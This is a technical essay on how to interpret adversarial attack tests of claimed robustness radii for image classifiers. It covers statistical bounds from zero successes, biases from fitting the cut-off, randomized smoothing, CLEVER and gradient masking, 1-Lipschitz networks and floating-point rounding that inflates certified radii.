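A single adversarial example within a claimed radius contradicts the claim, but it does not contradict an average figure, as Jung and Szyller (2026) point out in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*. A reported accuracy of 90% under attack already allows for failures on 10% of the inputs.

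A successful attack on an image within σ̂ shows that σ̂ is too large, because the validity distance cannot extend past a violation. The theorem guarantees only that some positive validity distance exists, and any finite list of violations is consistent with a smaller one. An attack test can therefore refute a particular value, such as 0.59 on MNIST, but not the theorem.

Failed attacks are harder to interpret than successful ones because their meaning depends on how thorough the search was. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which studies attacks on text classifiers, therefore recommends reporting failures together with the search procedure used.

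### A limit on the attack success rate

Zero successes do limit how often the same attacks would succeed on similar images. Suppose the tested images are an independent random sample from some population, and the attacks would succeed on a share q of that population. The chance of seeing no success in n images is then (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

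(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. For the 970 MNIST images within σ̂, the bound is 0.31%. If the attacks would succeed on more than 0.31% of such images, a sample of 970 would contain at least one success more than 95% of the time.

This differs from a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.31%, which would also depend on what one believed before the test, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. In their example, none of 167 patients has a serious reaction to a new contrast agent for medical imaging, which gives a bound of 1.8%. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. Starting from a prior distribution with that average, they calculate a 95% probability that the new agent's rate is below 0.11%.

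In the attack test, the reference distances already show that the robustness claim is false for two of the 970 MNIST images and four of the 745 GTSRB images, so zero would be a poor estimate of the violation rate on either dataset.

### From attack successes to violations

On GTSRB, the bound on the attack success rate is 3/745, or 0.40%, but the four known false claims are 0.54% of the same images. The two figures are compatible because attacks can miss violations. If a share v of the population has false claims and the attacks detect a violation with average probability p, they succeed on a share vp of the images. The bound on the violation rate is therefore

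v ≤ 3/(np).

This limit is 0.62% with n = 970 and p = 0.5, and 3.1% with the same n and p = 0.1. If p is zero, as it is for a single gradient step with two classes, the test gives no limit.

Veterinary epidemiologists face the same problem when they try to show that a herd or a country is free from an infection. In a review of their methods, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) give the chance of detecting an infection as 1 − (1 − πs)ⁿ, where π is the share of animals infected, s is the chance that an infected animal tests positive, and n is the number of animals tested. If π is instead the share of claims that are false, and p replaces s, the formula gives the chance that an attack test finds at least one violation.

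Suppose that the robustness claim is false for 0.2% of MNIST images within σ̂ of the boundary and that p is 0.5. The chance of at least one success in 970 images is 1 − (1 − 0.001)⁹⁷⁰, or about 62%, so the test would have zero successes 38% of the time. Lowering the bound on v to 0.1% with the same attacks would take about 6,000 images without a success. The MNIST test set has too few images for this, because it contains 10,000 and most are farther from the boundary than σ̂.

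Using better attacks to raise p from 0.5 to 1 only halves the bound. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves more generally that, with a fixed maximum number of trials, there is a failure rate below which a result of zero is uninformative. For example, if 0.01% of the MNIST claims were false, a test on 970 images with p = 0.5 would produce zero successes 95% of the time. If all the claims were true, it would produce zero every time, so the result hardly separates the two cases.

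The experiment gives a rough idea of p. Across the four datasets, the reference distances expose eight false claims within σ̂, and Brau and colleagues report successful attacks on two images. If those two are among the eight, the attacks detected a quarter of the known violations. With p = 0.25, the MNIST bound is 1.2%. Eight cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and p is probably lower for violations that the reference attacks also missed.

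The same method gives bounds when some attacks succeed. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 for one success, 7.8 for three and 10.5 for five. The table uses all images within σ̂. Where the text and the figure caption disagree, it gives both counts.

| Dataset | Images within σ̂ | Images with a successful attack | Bound on the attack success rate | Bound on the violation rate if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
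| MNIST | 970 | 0 | 0.31% | 0.62% |
| GTSRB | 745 | 0 | 0.40% | 0.81% |
| Fashion-MNIST, text | 715 | 1 | 0.66% | 1.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, caption | 715 | 3 | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| CIFAR-10, text | 852 | 1 | 0.56% | 1.1% |
| CIFAR-10, caption | 852 | 5 | 1.2% | 2.5% |

None of these bounds certifies any individual image. If 0.31% of claims were false, a batch of 1,000 would contain about three false ones on average, and the chance that all 1,000 were correct would be under 5%. The test cannot show which ones are false.

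### What counts as an independent trial

When four attacks are run on each of 970 images, n is 970, not the total of 3,880 results, because the number of images limits what the test can show about how common false claims are. Extra attacks on the same image can only raise p.

The choice of counting unit can change the upper limit considerably. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI systems, reports no false detections among 20 physical components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-detection rate. Counting each component separately in each operating regime gives 54 cases and a limit of 5.4%. The paper bases its conclusion on the 20 components and treats the finer count as descriptive.

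Similar images also reduce the amount of independent evidence. MNIST, for example, contains many digits by the same writer. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) describes a standard correction for grouped samples, the design effect 1 + (b − 1)c, where b is the number of cases per group and c is the correlation within a group. If the images came in groups of five with a correlation of 0.2, the design effect would be 1.8. The 970 images would then count as about 539 independent images, and the bound on the success rate would rise from 0.31% to 0.56%.

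### How fitting σ̂ shapes the result

A larger correction comes from the random 60% of test images that Brau and colleagues used to set σ̂. σ̂ is the smallest reference distance at which a claimed radius failed in this fitting set, so every fitting image with a smaller reference distance has a claimed radius no larger than that distance.

An attack on such an image can succeed only if it finds a shorter perturbation than the reference attacks did. If the reference distance is 0.40 and t(x) is 0.50, the attack budget is 0.34, so a successful perturbation must be about 14% shorter than the best one already found. Two of the four test attacks, DeepFool and DDN, also helped set the reference distance, and either one fails if it only repeats its earlier result. Zero successes on the fitting images therefore mainly check the reference distances and add little evidence about the claimed radii.

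If only the other 40% of the images count, n is about 388 on MNIST, assuming the same share of them lies within σ̂. The bound on the success rate is then 0.77%, and the bound on the violation rate is 1.5% at p = 0.5. On GTSRB, n is about 298 and the bounds are 1.0% and 2.0%.

### How many violations chance alone predicts

The definition of σ̂ also makes it possible to calculate how many violations to expect among the images outside the fitting set. Brau and colleagues do not make this calculation.

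Call an image a known violation if t(x) is more than ρ* times its reference distance, and list all known violations in order of that distance, nearest first. Each has a 60% chance of being in the fitting set. The first one on the list that is in the fitting set determines σ̂. Any earlier ones belong to the other 40% and lie within σ̂. If K is their number, then

P(K = k) = 0.4ᵏ × 0.6,

which is a geometric distribution with mean 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67. Suppose the known violations are at distances 0.41, 0.59, 0.63 and 0.70, and only the first is outside the fitting set. Then σ̂ is 0.59 and K is 1.

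This formula doesn't depend on the network or the quality of the claimed radius. If t(x) were a much worse estimate, there would be more violations and σ̂ would probably be smaller, but the expected number of unfitted violations within σ̂ would still be 0.67.

The chance of zero successes is 60%, and the chance of exactly one is 24%. The zeros on MNIST and GTSRB and the single successes given in the text for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 are therefore unsurprising. Their total is two, and the expected total for four datasets is 2.67. The caption's counts are more surprising, since the chance of three or more successes is 6.4% and the chance of five or more is 1.0%.

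The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The fitting set is a random 60% of the images, and each violation falls into it independently. Drawing exactly 60% of several thousand images makes almost no difference to the result.
- No two known violations have the same reference distance, and the list does not run out before one falls in the fitting set.
- Brau and colleagues used the same reference distances to set σ̂ and to count the images within it.
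- The bounded attacks succeed on every known violation and on no other image.

The last assumption is doubtful. The attacks apparently missed known violations on MNIST and GTSRB, which lowers the count. Finding a perturbation shorter than the reference distance would raise the count, even on a fitting image, which might explain the three and five in the caption.

Directly counting known violations avoids that assumption. If one image per dataset is left out as the one that set σ̂, the reference distances give one violation on MNIST, none on Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, and three on GTSRB. The chance of four or more violations in total is 29%, so these counts also fit the calculation.

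The size of σ̂ is better evidence of the claimed radius's quality than the number of successes within that radius. On MNIST, about 582 fitting images are closer to the boundary than the first known violation in the fitting set. That limits the average rate of known violations in this region to roughly 3/582, or 0.52%, with 95% confidence. But this evidence comes from the reference attacks and was available before anyone ran the bounded attacks.

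### What a clean split would change

A clean test would set the cut-off on one group of images and count successes only on another. Because Brau and colleagues drew the fitting set at random, the other 40% of the images already form a suitable second group, and reporting the results for that group separately would be enough.

Even then, the expected count would depend largely on the relative size of the groups. If a share s of the images is used for fitting, the expected number of known violations within σ̂ in the rest is (1 − s)/s. This is 9 when 10% of the images are used for fitting, but only 0.11 when 90% are used, which makes a count of zero very likely. Repeating the random split many times would show how much σ̂ varies, but the average count would approach (1 − s)/s.

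A tester can avoid this by fixing a smaller cut-off, such as half of σ̂, before looking at the second group. The number of successes below that cut-off would then depend on how common violations are there. Lowering the cut-off after a success and recounting on the same images would make a count of zero uninformative, since a low enough cut-off always produces zero.

### Other images and images chosen by an attacker

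The bound applies to the average violation rate over images like those in the sample, which are correctly classified test images close to the boundary of one trained network. Suppose 1% of these images are blurred, and the claim is false for 10% of the blurred images and 0.1% of the sharp ones. The overall violation rate is then 0.2%, and a test on 970 images with p = 0.5 would find no violations 38% of the time. If half the images in use are blurred, the violation rate is about 5%.

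Jung and Szyller show that attack success can depend strongly on which images are attacked. They gave a wrong label to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, chosen because they expected them to lie near the boundary, and trained a network to resist attacks. They then searched for small perturbations that restored the original label. This worked on 91.10% of the planted images whose wrong label the network had learned, while an attack with the same budget succeeded on 36.82% of ordinary images. The network's accuracy under attack on the ordinary test set was 51.31%, close to the 49.43% of a network trained without planted images, so the usual measure did not reveal the weakness. Because the planted images were deliberately chosen as bad cases, their success rate does not estimate the rate for natural images.

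An attacker who can choose the input needs only one violation, however rare violations are. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million random points, so the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 0.000015%. A gradient search that stayed on the spheres still found errors. On the inner sphere, which has radius 1, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error found was 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

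False claimed radii can be as rare as those ordinary classification errors and as easy to find on purpose. For the classifier with a square boundary, the gradient search fails for inputs diagonally outside a corner, which make up about 0.04% of the area outside the square and within 0.001 of it. A random sample of 970 points from that area would contain none of these inputs 68% of the time, but an attacker who knows the classifier can choose one deliberately.

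## How the tightness of the distance estimate affects the conclusion

An attack within the claimed radius can succeed only if that radius is larger than the true distance to the decision boundary. The number of successful attacks does not measure how far apart the two are. For example, if an image is 0.40 from the boundary, every attack fails whether the claimed radius is 0.39 or 0.004, although a radius of 0.004 is nearly useless.

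### Errors in each direction

The table takes one invented image with a boundary distance of 0.40 and changes the estimates.

| Case | t(x) | Divisor | Claimed radius | Reference distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good estimate | 0.44 | 1.461 | 0.30 | 0.41 | Correct claim, every attack fails |
| t(x) too large | 0.73 | 1.461 | 0.50 | 0.41 | False claim, a good attack succeeds |
| Claimed radius too small | 0.44 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.41 | Correct claim, every attack fails |
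| Reference distance too large | 0.73 | 1.461 | 0.50 | 0.55 | False claim, not counted when setting σ̂ |

If t(x) is too large, a successful attack refutes the claimed radius but provides little information about the network, whose boundary is 0.40 away throughout the table. A comparison between networks can also make the less robust one look more robust. Suppose network A's boundary is 2.0 from a typical image and the search returns 4.0, while network B's boundary is 0.02 away and the search returns 0.02. The claimed radius is then 2.74 for A, which is false, and 0.014 for B, which is correct. An attack test would find many successes on A and none on B, even though changing A's answer takes a perturbation a hundred times as long as changing B's.

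If the claimed radius is far too small, it is easy to get a count of zero successful attacks. With a divisor of 20, t(x) could be almost twenty times the true distance and the claim would still be correct. In that case, the zero count is not evidence that the estimate is accurate or that the attacks are strong.

The divisor ρ* prevents this problem. Because t(x) is never smaller than d(x), t(x)/1.461 is at least 68% of d(x). If the claimed radius is capped at σ̂, this lower bound no longer holds. On CIFAR-10, for example, an image 2.0 from the boundary would have a capped radius of 0.13, or 6.5% of the true distance.

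If the reference distance is too large, the test can miss a false claim. In the last row of the table, t(x) is 1.83 times the true distance but only 1.33 times the reference distance, so the image does not count as a violation when σ̂ is set. If it would have been the nearest violation, σ̂ moves outwards to the next one. The error also makes the claimed radius appear valid, because it is 91% of the reference distance but 125% of the true distance.

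### Raising the budget until attacks succeed

A complementary test estimates how far a claimed radius falls below the true distance to the decision boundary, d(x). The tester repeats the attack with budgets of, for example, 1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 3 times the claimed radius and records the smallest multiple at which it succeeds on each image. If the claimed radius is 0.20 and the attack first succeeds at 1.5 times that radius, d(x) is at most 0.30. If the claim is also correct, d(x) is between 0.20 and 0.30.

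Attacks at larger radii help in interpreting a count of zero at the claimed radius. Suppose attacks on 1,000 images never succeed at the claimed radius but succeed on 600 of them at 1.1 times that radius. The attacks can find perturbations only slightly longer than the radius, so they would probably have found some within it if many had existed. If the attacks first succeed at 5 times the radius, either the claimed radius is far below the true distance to the boundary or the attacks are weak, so the count of zero is little evidence that the claim is correct.

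For t(x)/ρ*, the result at 1.5 times the radius is almost certain in advance. That budget is 1.027 times t(x), and the search has already found a boundary crossing at t(x). A step of that length in the search direction ends just past the crossing, so it changes the answer unless the line re-enters the original class in between. Testing at this multiple therefore checks that the attack code works with little extra work, but only multiples between 1 and 1.461 provide new information about the radius.

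### The gap in randomized smoothing

Certified radii can leave much more room. Randomized smoothing is a way of turning any classifier, called the base classifier, into a new one with a certified radius. The new classifier adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the base classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent class. Let τ be the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, p_A the probability of the most frequent class and p_B that of the runner-up. The radius that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proposed in 2019 is

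(τ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With τ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.32. In practice the probabilities come from random samples, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. It also covers the smoothed classifier and not the base classifier.

In the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau and colleagues derive the formula from a bound on slope. Applying Φ⁻¹ to a smoothed probability gives a function that changes by at most 1/τ per unit of distance. One class's lead over another, measured between these transformed probabilities, therefore changes by at most 2/τ per unit of distance, and dividing the lead by 2/τ gives the radius.

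For a two-class base classifier with a flat boundary, the certified radius equals the true distance to the smoothed classifier's decision boundary. If the base classifier's boundary is curved or has several parts, the radius can be smaller than that distance. For example, suppose the input is a single number and the base classifier returns class A between −1 and 1 and class B elsewhere. With τ = 1, about 68% of the noisy copies of the input 0 stay in class A, which gives a certified radius of 0.48. The smoothed classifier keeps its answer up to a distance of 0.93, or 1.96 times the certified radius. An attack at 1.5 times the certified radius must therefore fail, but one at twice the radius can succeed.

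The gap arises because the formula uses only the two probabilities. A classifier with a single boundary point at 0.48 would also put 68% of the copies in class A, with all the others on one side, and the certificate has to be valid for that classifier too. In the example, the copies outside class A are split evenly between the two sides, which makes the answer harder to change.

In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Zhang and Frank (2026) cite Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's observation that the true robust radius in classification is often at least twice the certified radius. They measured the gap for a regression task, in which a network predicts the rotation angle of an MNIST digit instead of its class. The smoothed prediction is the network's average output over noisy copies of the image. No perturbation smaller than the certified radius can move this average by more than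 10°.

To calculate the radius, they find the function whose average could move most among all those that match certain measurements of the network. If the only measurement is the variance C of the predictions under noise, the radius for a tolerance ε is

τ · √(ln(1 + ε²/C)).

This is 0.42 when τ = 0.5, the tolerance is 10° and the predictions have a standard deviation of 10°. The main method also uses the average prediction, its limits and the length of its gradient. Adding the gradient raised the average radius on the rotation task from 0.090 to 0.210 when each version used its best noise level.

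Zhang and Frank tested the main method on 100 images, ten of each digit, with τ = 0.5. For each image, they used a binary search to find the largest radius at which PGD could not move the smoothed prediction by more than 10°. They ran PGD with five restarts of 100 steps each and 2,000 noisy copies at every step. They used the same noise throughout so that random differences between samples would not look like effects of the perturbation.

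The search stopped at a radius of 5.0, and Zhang and Frank left out the 18 images on which it reached this limit. On the other 82, the certified radius averaged 0.146 and the attack-based radius 0.504. The attack-based radius was on average 3.41 times the certified radius, with a median of 3.48. For t(x)/ρ*, by contrast, the true distance is at most 1.461 times the claimed radius.

Leaving out the 18 images makes the average gap look smaller. The reported averages for the 82 images and for all 100 imply that the excluded images had an average certified radius of about 0.20. Their ratios must then average at least 25, which would raise the average over all 100 to at least 7. A perturbation of length 5 can turn 25 pixels from black to white. Either the smoothed prediction barely depends on the image at this noise level, or PGD failed on those images.

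A failed attack always makes the gap look larger, because the search then accepts a radius that is too large. The paper's appendix calls this error an underestimate of the radius, but by the paper's definition it is an overestimate. The attack also had to keep pixel values between 0 and 1, which the certificate does not require. For both reasons, the true gap on the 82 images may be smaller than 3.4.

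On two of the 82 images, or 2.4%, the attack-based radius was smaller than the certified one, at 0.39 and 0.65 times its size. Zhang and Frank attribute this to sampling error in the variance and gradient, and point out that a 95% confidence level allows a failure rate of about 5%. But two failures in 82 are compatible with a true rate of up to 7.5%. A confidence interval that misses the true variance does not necessarily make the radius false, because the radius is usually less than a third of the distance at which the attack succeeds. With that much room, well under 5% of certificates should be false. The confidence intervals rest on a large-sample approximation, so the 5% is not strictly guaranteed.

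### CLEVER and the largest gradient

CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) is, like t(x)/ρ, an estimated radius without a proof. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) start from a slope certificate, which divides the lead over a rival class by the length of the steepest gradient of that lead near x. Finding that gradient exactly is infeasible for a large network, so they estimate it from random samples.

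1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 around x and compute the length of the gradient at each.
2. Keep only the largest length.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to the 500 maxima, and take its upper end as the steepest gradient.
5. Divide the lead by this value, and use 5 if the result is larger than 5.

The fourth step comes from extreme value theory. If the maximum of many independent samples, suitably rescaled, converges to a distribution, that distribution must belong to one of three families. The reverse Weibull family suits a quantity with an upper limit. If the lead is 1.2, the largest sampled gradient is 2.3 and the fitted upper limit is 2.5, the CLEVER score is 0.48. Using the largest sample directly would give 0.52.

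Weng and colleagues tested how well the distribution fitted the maxima and found the fit acceptable for at least 93% of images on every network. However, a good fit to the samples does not guarantee that the estimated upper end is correct. In 784 dimensions, only about 1 in 2,600 points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 5 is within 4.95 of its centre. Almost all the samples therefore measure gradients at a distance of about 5 from x and can easily miss a steep slope closer to it, whereas the strongest Euclidean attack on the MNIST networks needed perturbations with an average length below 3.

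They also compared the scores with attacks on three ImageNet networks, using 100 images and the full number of samples. In the results below, the attacks targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability.

| Network and norm | Average CLEVER score | Average attack distance | Images with a score above the attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Euclidean | 0.357 | 0.767 | 4% |
| MobileNet, Euclidean | 0.617 | 0.837 | 4% |
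| Inception-v3, Euclidean | 0.524 | 0.628 | 25% |
| Inception-v3, maximum | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0% |

A score above the attack distance is certainly too large to be a safe radius. Scores exceeded the attack distance most often on Inception-v3 in the Euclidean norm, where the average score came closest to the average attack distance. In the maximum norm, the same network had no failures, but its average score was only about a fifth of the attack distance, so even a large error in the estimated gradient would have gone unnoticed.

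### The dispute over masked gradients

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that random samples can miss the steep parts of a function. In his example, a staircase function in front of a network rounds each pixel value up to the next of 255 levels. This barely changes the image, so the network stays about as easy to fool. But the staircase is flat between its jumps, so every sampled gradient is zero, and CLEVER gives the network a very high score, as if its output were constant.

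The slope certificate does not apply to functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a very steep ramp. Suppose the ramps take up one ten-billionth of each step. The 512,000 samples for a 784-pixel image contain about 400 million pixel values, but there is a 96% chance that none of them falls on a ramp.

Rounding errors can have the same effect on an ordinary network, for instance when the gradient of a saturated unit rounds to zero. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a user who sees a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate failed. Goodfellow notes that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." The gradient-line search would at least fail visibly on the staircase, because a zero gradient gives it no direction to follow. But if the gradient is nonzero and points the wrong way, t(x) becomes too large, also without warning.

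Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that they intended the score for people who design a network and know its components. Such a user can apply the staircase when computing the network's scores but treat it as returning its input unchanged when computing gradients, a technique called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. They added that CLEVER uses the class scores before they are converted into probabilities, which avoids one source of vanishing gradients, and that it samples many random points, so some are likely to fall outside a small region where gradients are masked.

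They tried the technique on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two transformations that mask gradients. One reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and the other applied JPEG compression. Neither raised the score. For the runner-up class, it averaged 0.142 without a transformation, 0.102 with fewer bits and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

The approximation handles the staircase example but not the objection about silent failures. Goodfellow had already accepted that a user who knows about the staircase could remove it, but a user who does not know that the gradients are masked has no reason to apply the approximation. The Inception-v3 results are a separate problem, because a quarter of those scores were too large even though the network had no deliberate masking.

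Weng and colleagues also tested a version based on the gradient and Hessian certificate, estimating the Hessian norm from samples. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with smooth activations, both versions gave average radii roughly four to seven times smaller than the average attack distances. So the same approach can give radii that are too large on one network and far below the attack distances on another, and a reader can't tell which has happened from the score alone.

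### CLEVER and the gradient-line radius at equal cost

Brau and colleagues compared t(x)/ρ* with CLEVER on the images within σ̂ of the boundary. They counted a failure whenever the claimed radius equaled or exceeded the reference distance, so the table includes the violations on MNIST and GTSRB that the bounded attacks apparently missed.

| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
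| Images | 970 | 715 | 852 | 745 |
| Average t(x)/ρ* | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Average CLEVER score | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Failures of t(x)/ρ* | 0.21% | 0.14% | 0.12% | 0.54% |
| Failures of CLEVER | 32.27% | 42.66% | 48.94% | 66.58% |

The difference is enormous, but CLEVER had only 20 evaluations per class, compared with the recommended 512,000. With fewer samples, the largest gradient found is usually smaller, which makes the estimated gradient too small and the score too large. Brau and colleagues chose the limit to match the computation used by their own search. The comparison shows that t(x)/ρ* is much more reliable with this little computation, but not how CLEVER would do with its normal settings. On Inception-v3, at the speed that Weng and colleagues report, the normal 500 batches would take about 74 minutes for one image and one target class.

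The choice of images also favours t(x)/ρ*, because Brau and colleagues had fitted σ̂ to that estimate's failures and not to CLEVER's. A fairer comparison would use a distance limit chosen without looking at either method's failures.

### Networks whose output gives the distance

Estimating the distance is unnecessary if the network's output already gives a safe radius. This is the case for a two-class network whose score f is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. The slope certificate is then |f(x)|, so a single forward pass gives a certified radius, ignoring rounding errors.

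Designers obtain this property layer by layer, because a chain of 1-Lipschitz layers is itself 1-Lipschitz. A linear layer is 1-Lipschitz if its weight matrix is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves lengths. The tutorial by Brau and colleagues describes several ways to train such layers. Adding a penalty to the training loss usually makes the matrices only approximately orthogonal. Alternatively, a formula can convert unrestricted parameters into orthogonal matrices, or the optimiser can be restricted to such matrices.

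A large lead for the correct class is weak evidence of a large distance to the boundary unless there is a known limit on how fast the lead can shrink as the input changes. The tutorial shows this around a CIFAR-10 image. On an ordinary ResNet-56, the correct class leads by 10.2, but the lead disappears within a distance of about 0.07. On a 1-Lipschitz network, the certified radius is about 0.24.

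A certified radius from a 1-Lipschitz network can be much smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary. If the score rises by only 0.5 per unit of distance from the boundary to x, the radius is half the true distance. The two are equal only if the score rises at the full rate of 1, in which case the score is the signed distance to the boundary. The four researchers who designed the attack test pursued this idea in 2023 with unitary-gradient networks, whose gradient has length 1.

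Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023), in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train a network to approximate the signed distance. Their task is to separate normal data from anomalies without any examples of anomalies. They start with random points, move them towards the network's current boundary and use them as artificial anomalies. For a label y of +1 or −1, the loss is

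λ · max(0, m − y f(x)) − y f(x).

The constant λ sets the weight of the first term, which penalises points whose score has the wrong sign or is within a margin m of zero. The second term rewards a large score on the correct side. Because the slope cannot exceed 1, the score reaches its maximum only by rising at that rate. Béthune and colleagues prove that the best solution equals the signed distance up to a shift of m, provided that the artificial anomalies fill the space around the normal data, leaving a small gap.

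Training does not always reach that solution, but the network stays 1-Lipschitz because the limit comes from its architecture. Imperfect training can make |f(x)| smaller than the distance to the network's own boundary, never larger. This is the reverse of the gradient-line search, where every error makes t(x) too large. On a two-class 1-Lipschitz network, the two can be combined:

|f(x)| ≤ d(x) ≤ t(x).

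If the score is 0.24 and the gradient-line distance is 0.27, the certified radius is at least 0.24/0.27, or about 89%, of the true distance. The search along the gradient line then measures how tight the estimate is, without relying on a divisor.

These networks had become much larger by 2026. The LipNeXt design, published that year, extends the approach to models with billions of parameters. According to the tutorial, though, no known transformer has certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The attention layers in a standard transformer multiply parts of the input by one another, so their slope has no upper limit. Training for larger radii also tends to reduce ordinary accuracy. More training data helps, but slowly. Doubling it on CIFAR-10 adds about 5% to the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certificate at the chosen radius.

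Ordinary networks, such as the four in the attack test, have no useful limit on their slope, so their owners would have to train a replacement to get a radius from one forward pass. Randomized smoothing works with an existing network but needs many noisy evaluations for each answer. Computing t(x)/ρ* requires neither retraining nor many evaluations.

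## Attacks inside radii that come with a proof

No attack can succeed inside a certified radius if the proof is correct and covers the program being run. A single success therefore shows that there is an error, but it may not be in the mathematics. Proofs about neural networks usually assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round most results, and the code that computes the radius can contain bugs.

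### How rounding inflates a radius

For a linear classifier, |f(x)|/‖w‖ is the exact distance to the boundary, but a computer can return a larger number because floating-point arithmetic keeps only a fixed number of significant binary digits (24 in single precision and 53 in double precision).

The score f(a, b) = a + b − 16,777,216 is exactly 3 at the input (16,777,218, 1). Its gradient has length √2, so the decision boundary is 2.12 away. Single precision cannot represent odd whole numbers above 16,777,216, so a + b is rounded from 16,777,219 to 16,777,220. This makes the computed score 4 and the computed radius 2.83. The perturbation (−2, −1.75) has length 2.66, which is inside the computed radius, but it makes the score negative in both exact and single-precision arithmetic.

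In *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched systematically for such violations. The errors are usually far smaller than in the previous example. For one MNIST image with pixel values from 0 to 255, the computed radius was 333.6087764918925, and a perturbation of computed length 333.6087764918924 changed the model's answer.

### Searching among neighbouring numbers

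Their attack has four steps:

1. Find the direction of the shortest route to the boundary. For a linear classifier this is the direction of w. For a ReLU network, the attack takes small steps and recomputes the gradient of the difference between two class scores after each one.
2. Take the perturbation in that direction whose length equals the computed radius.
3. Replace each coordinate at random with one of five values: itself, or one of the two nearest floating-point numbers on either side.
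4. Repeat the third step many times, and look for a version that changes the answer and is no longer than the radius.

PGD and the attack from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* do not find these examples. There are far too many floating-point values to try (about 131,000 between 10 and 10 + 2⁻³², for example), and the gradient does not show whether a result will round up or down. Ordinary attacks could therefore all fail even if the program often computes radii that are slightly too large.

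Rounding also affects the computed length of the perturbation, so Jin and colleagues measure it in two ways. Their weak criterion uses the length as ordinary software computes it. Their strong criterion uses a guaranteed upper bound on the true length, and only this criterion rules out perturbations slightly longer than the radius.

| Target | Cases | Success, weak criterion | Success, strong criterion |
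|---|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | 10,000 per input dimension | levels off around 50% | levels off around 5% |
| Linear support vector machines on MNIST, highest rate among 45 digit pairs | about 2,000 images per pair | 23.24% | 0.16% |
| Network with one hidden unit, β-CROWN verifier | 2,078 images | 2.6% | not tested |
| Network with 100 hidden units, mixed-integer verifier | 9,671 images | 15.83% | not tested |
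| The same design with positive hidden-layer weights | 8,406 images | 60.76% | not tested |

The random classifiers had up to 100 inputs, and some of their weak success rates were slightly above 50%. Jin and colleagues explain the plateau by rounding. The attack works only if the radius was rounded up, and a radius is about as likely to round up as down. The large difference between the success rates under the two criteria suggests that many of the weak successes also depend on rounding in the measured length. On the support vector machines, the highest strong success rate corresponds to about three images.

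The network results measure something different from the linear ones, because the verifiers take a radius as input and either certify it or do not, instead of returning one. Jin and colleagues first found an adversarial example by moving in steps of 0.00001, then ran the verifier on a radius equal to the length of that perturbation. The verifier should never have certified that radius, so the 15.83% is an error rate for radii set exactly at a known adversarial example. The rate for radii well short of the boundary could be much lower.

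They also report success rates of up to 21.11% against randomized smoothing, whose certificates had an allowed failure rate of 0.1%. Rounding probably explains little of this, since the highest rate came from a smoothed classifier that used 100 noisy copies per image and fell to 4.79% with 10,000 copies. The certificate applies to the class with the highest exact probability, but a vote among 100 copies can pick a different class. If the most probable class has probability 0.52 and there is one rival, the rival wins the vote about 31% of the time. The attack tried 1,000 neighbouring perturbations per image and counted a success if any of them changed the answer, so one unlucky vote would have been enough. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to the allowed failure rate.

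### Why a small safety margin is not enough

Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a small constant from every radius does not fix the problem in general, because the error depends on the number of inputs, the number of operations and the size of the values. They constructed a linear classifier for which the error in the radius reached about 1,000, and report that attacks can succeed even after subtracting 0.1.

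That classifier is extreme. It has 1,000 inputs of 3.3 billion each and weights of 3.3 billionths, so its radius is about 3 × 10¹⁶. An error of 1,000 is only about three parts in 10¹⁴ of that radius, and lowering the radius by a tiny percentage would cover it. But a fixed percentage is not safe either, because in the single-precision example above, two large numbers nearly cancel and the computed radius is a third too large.

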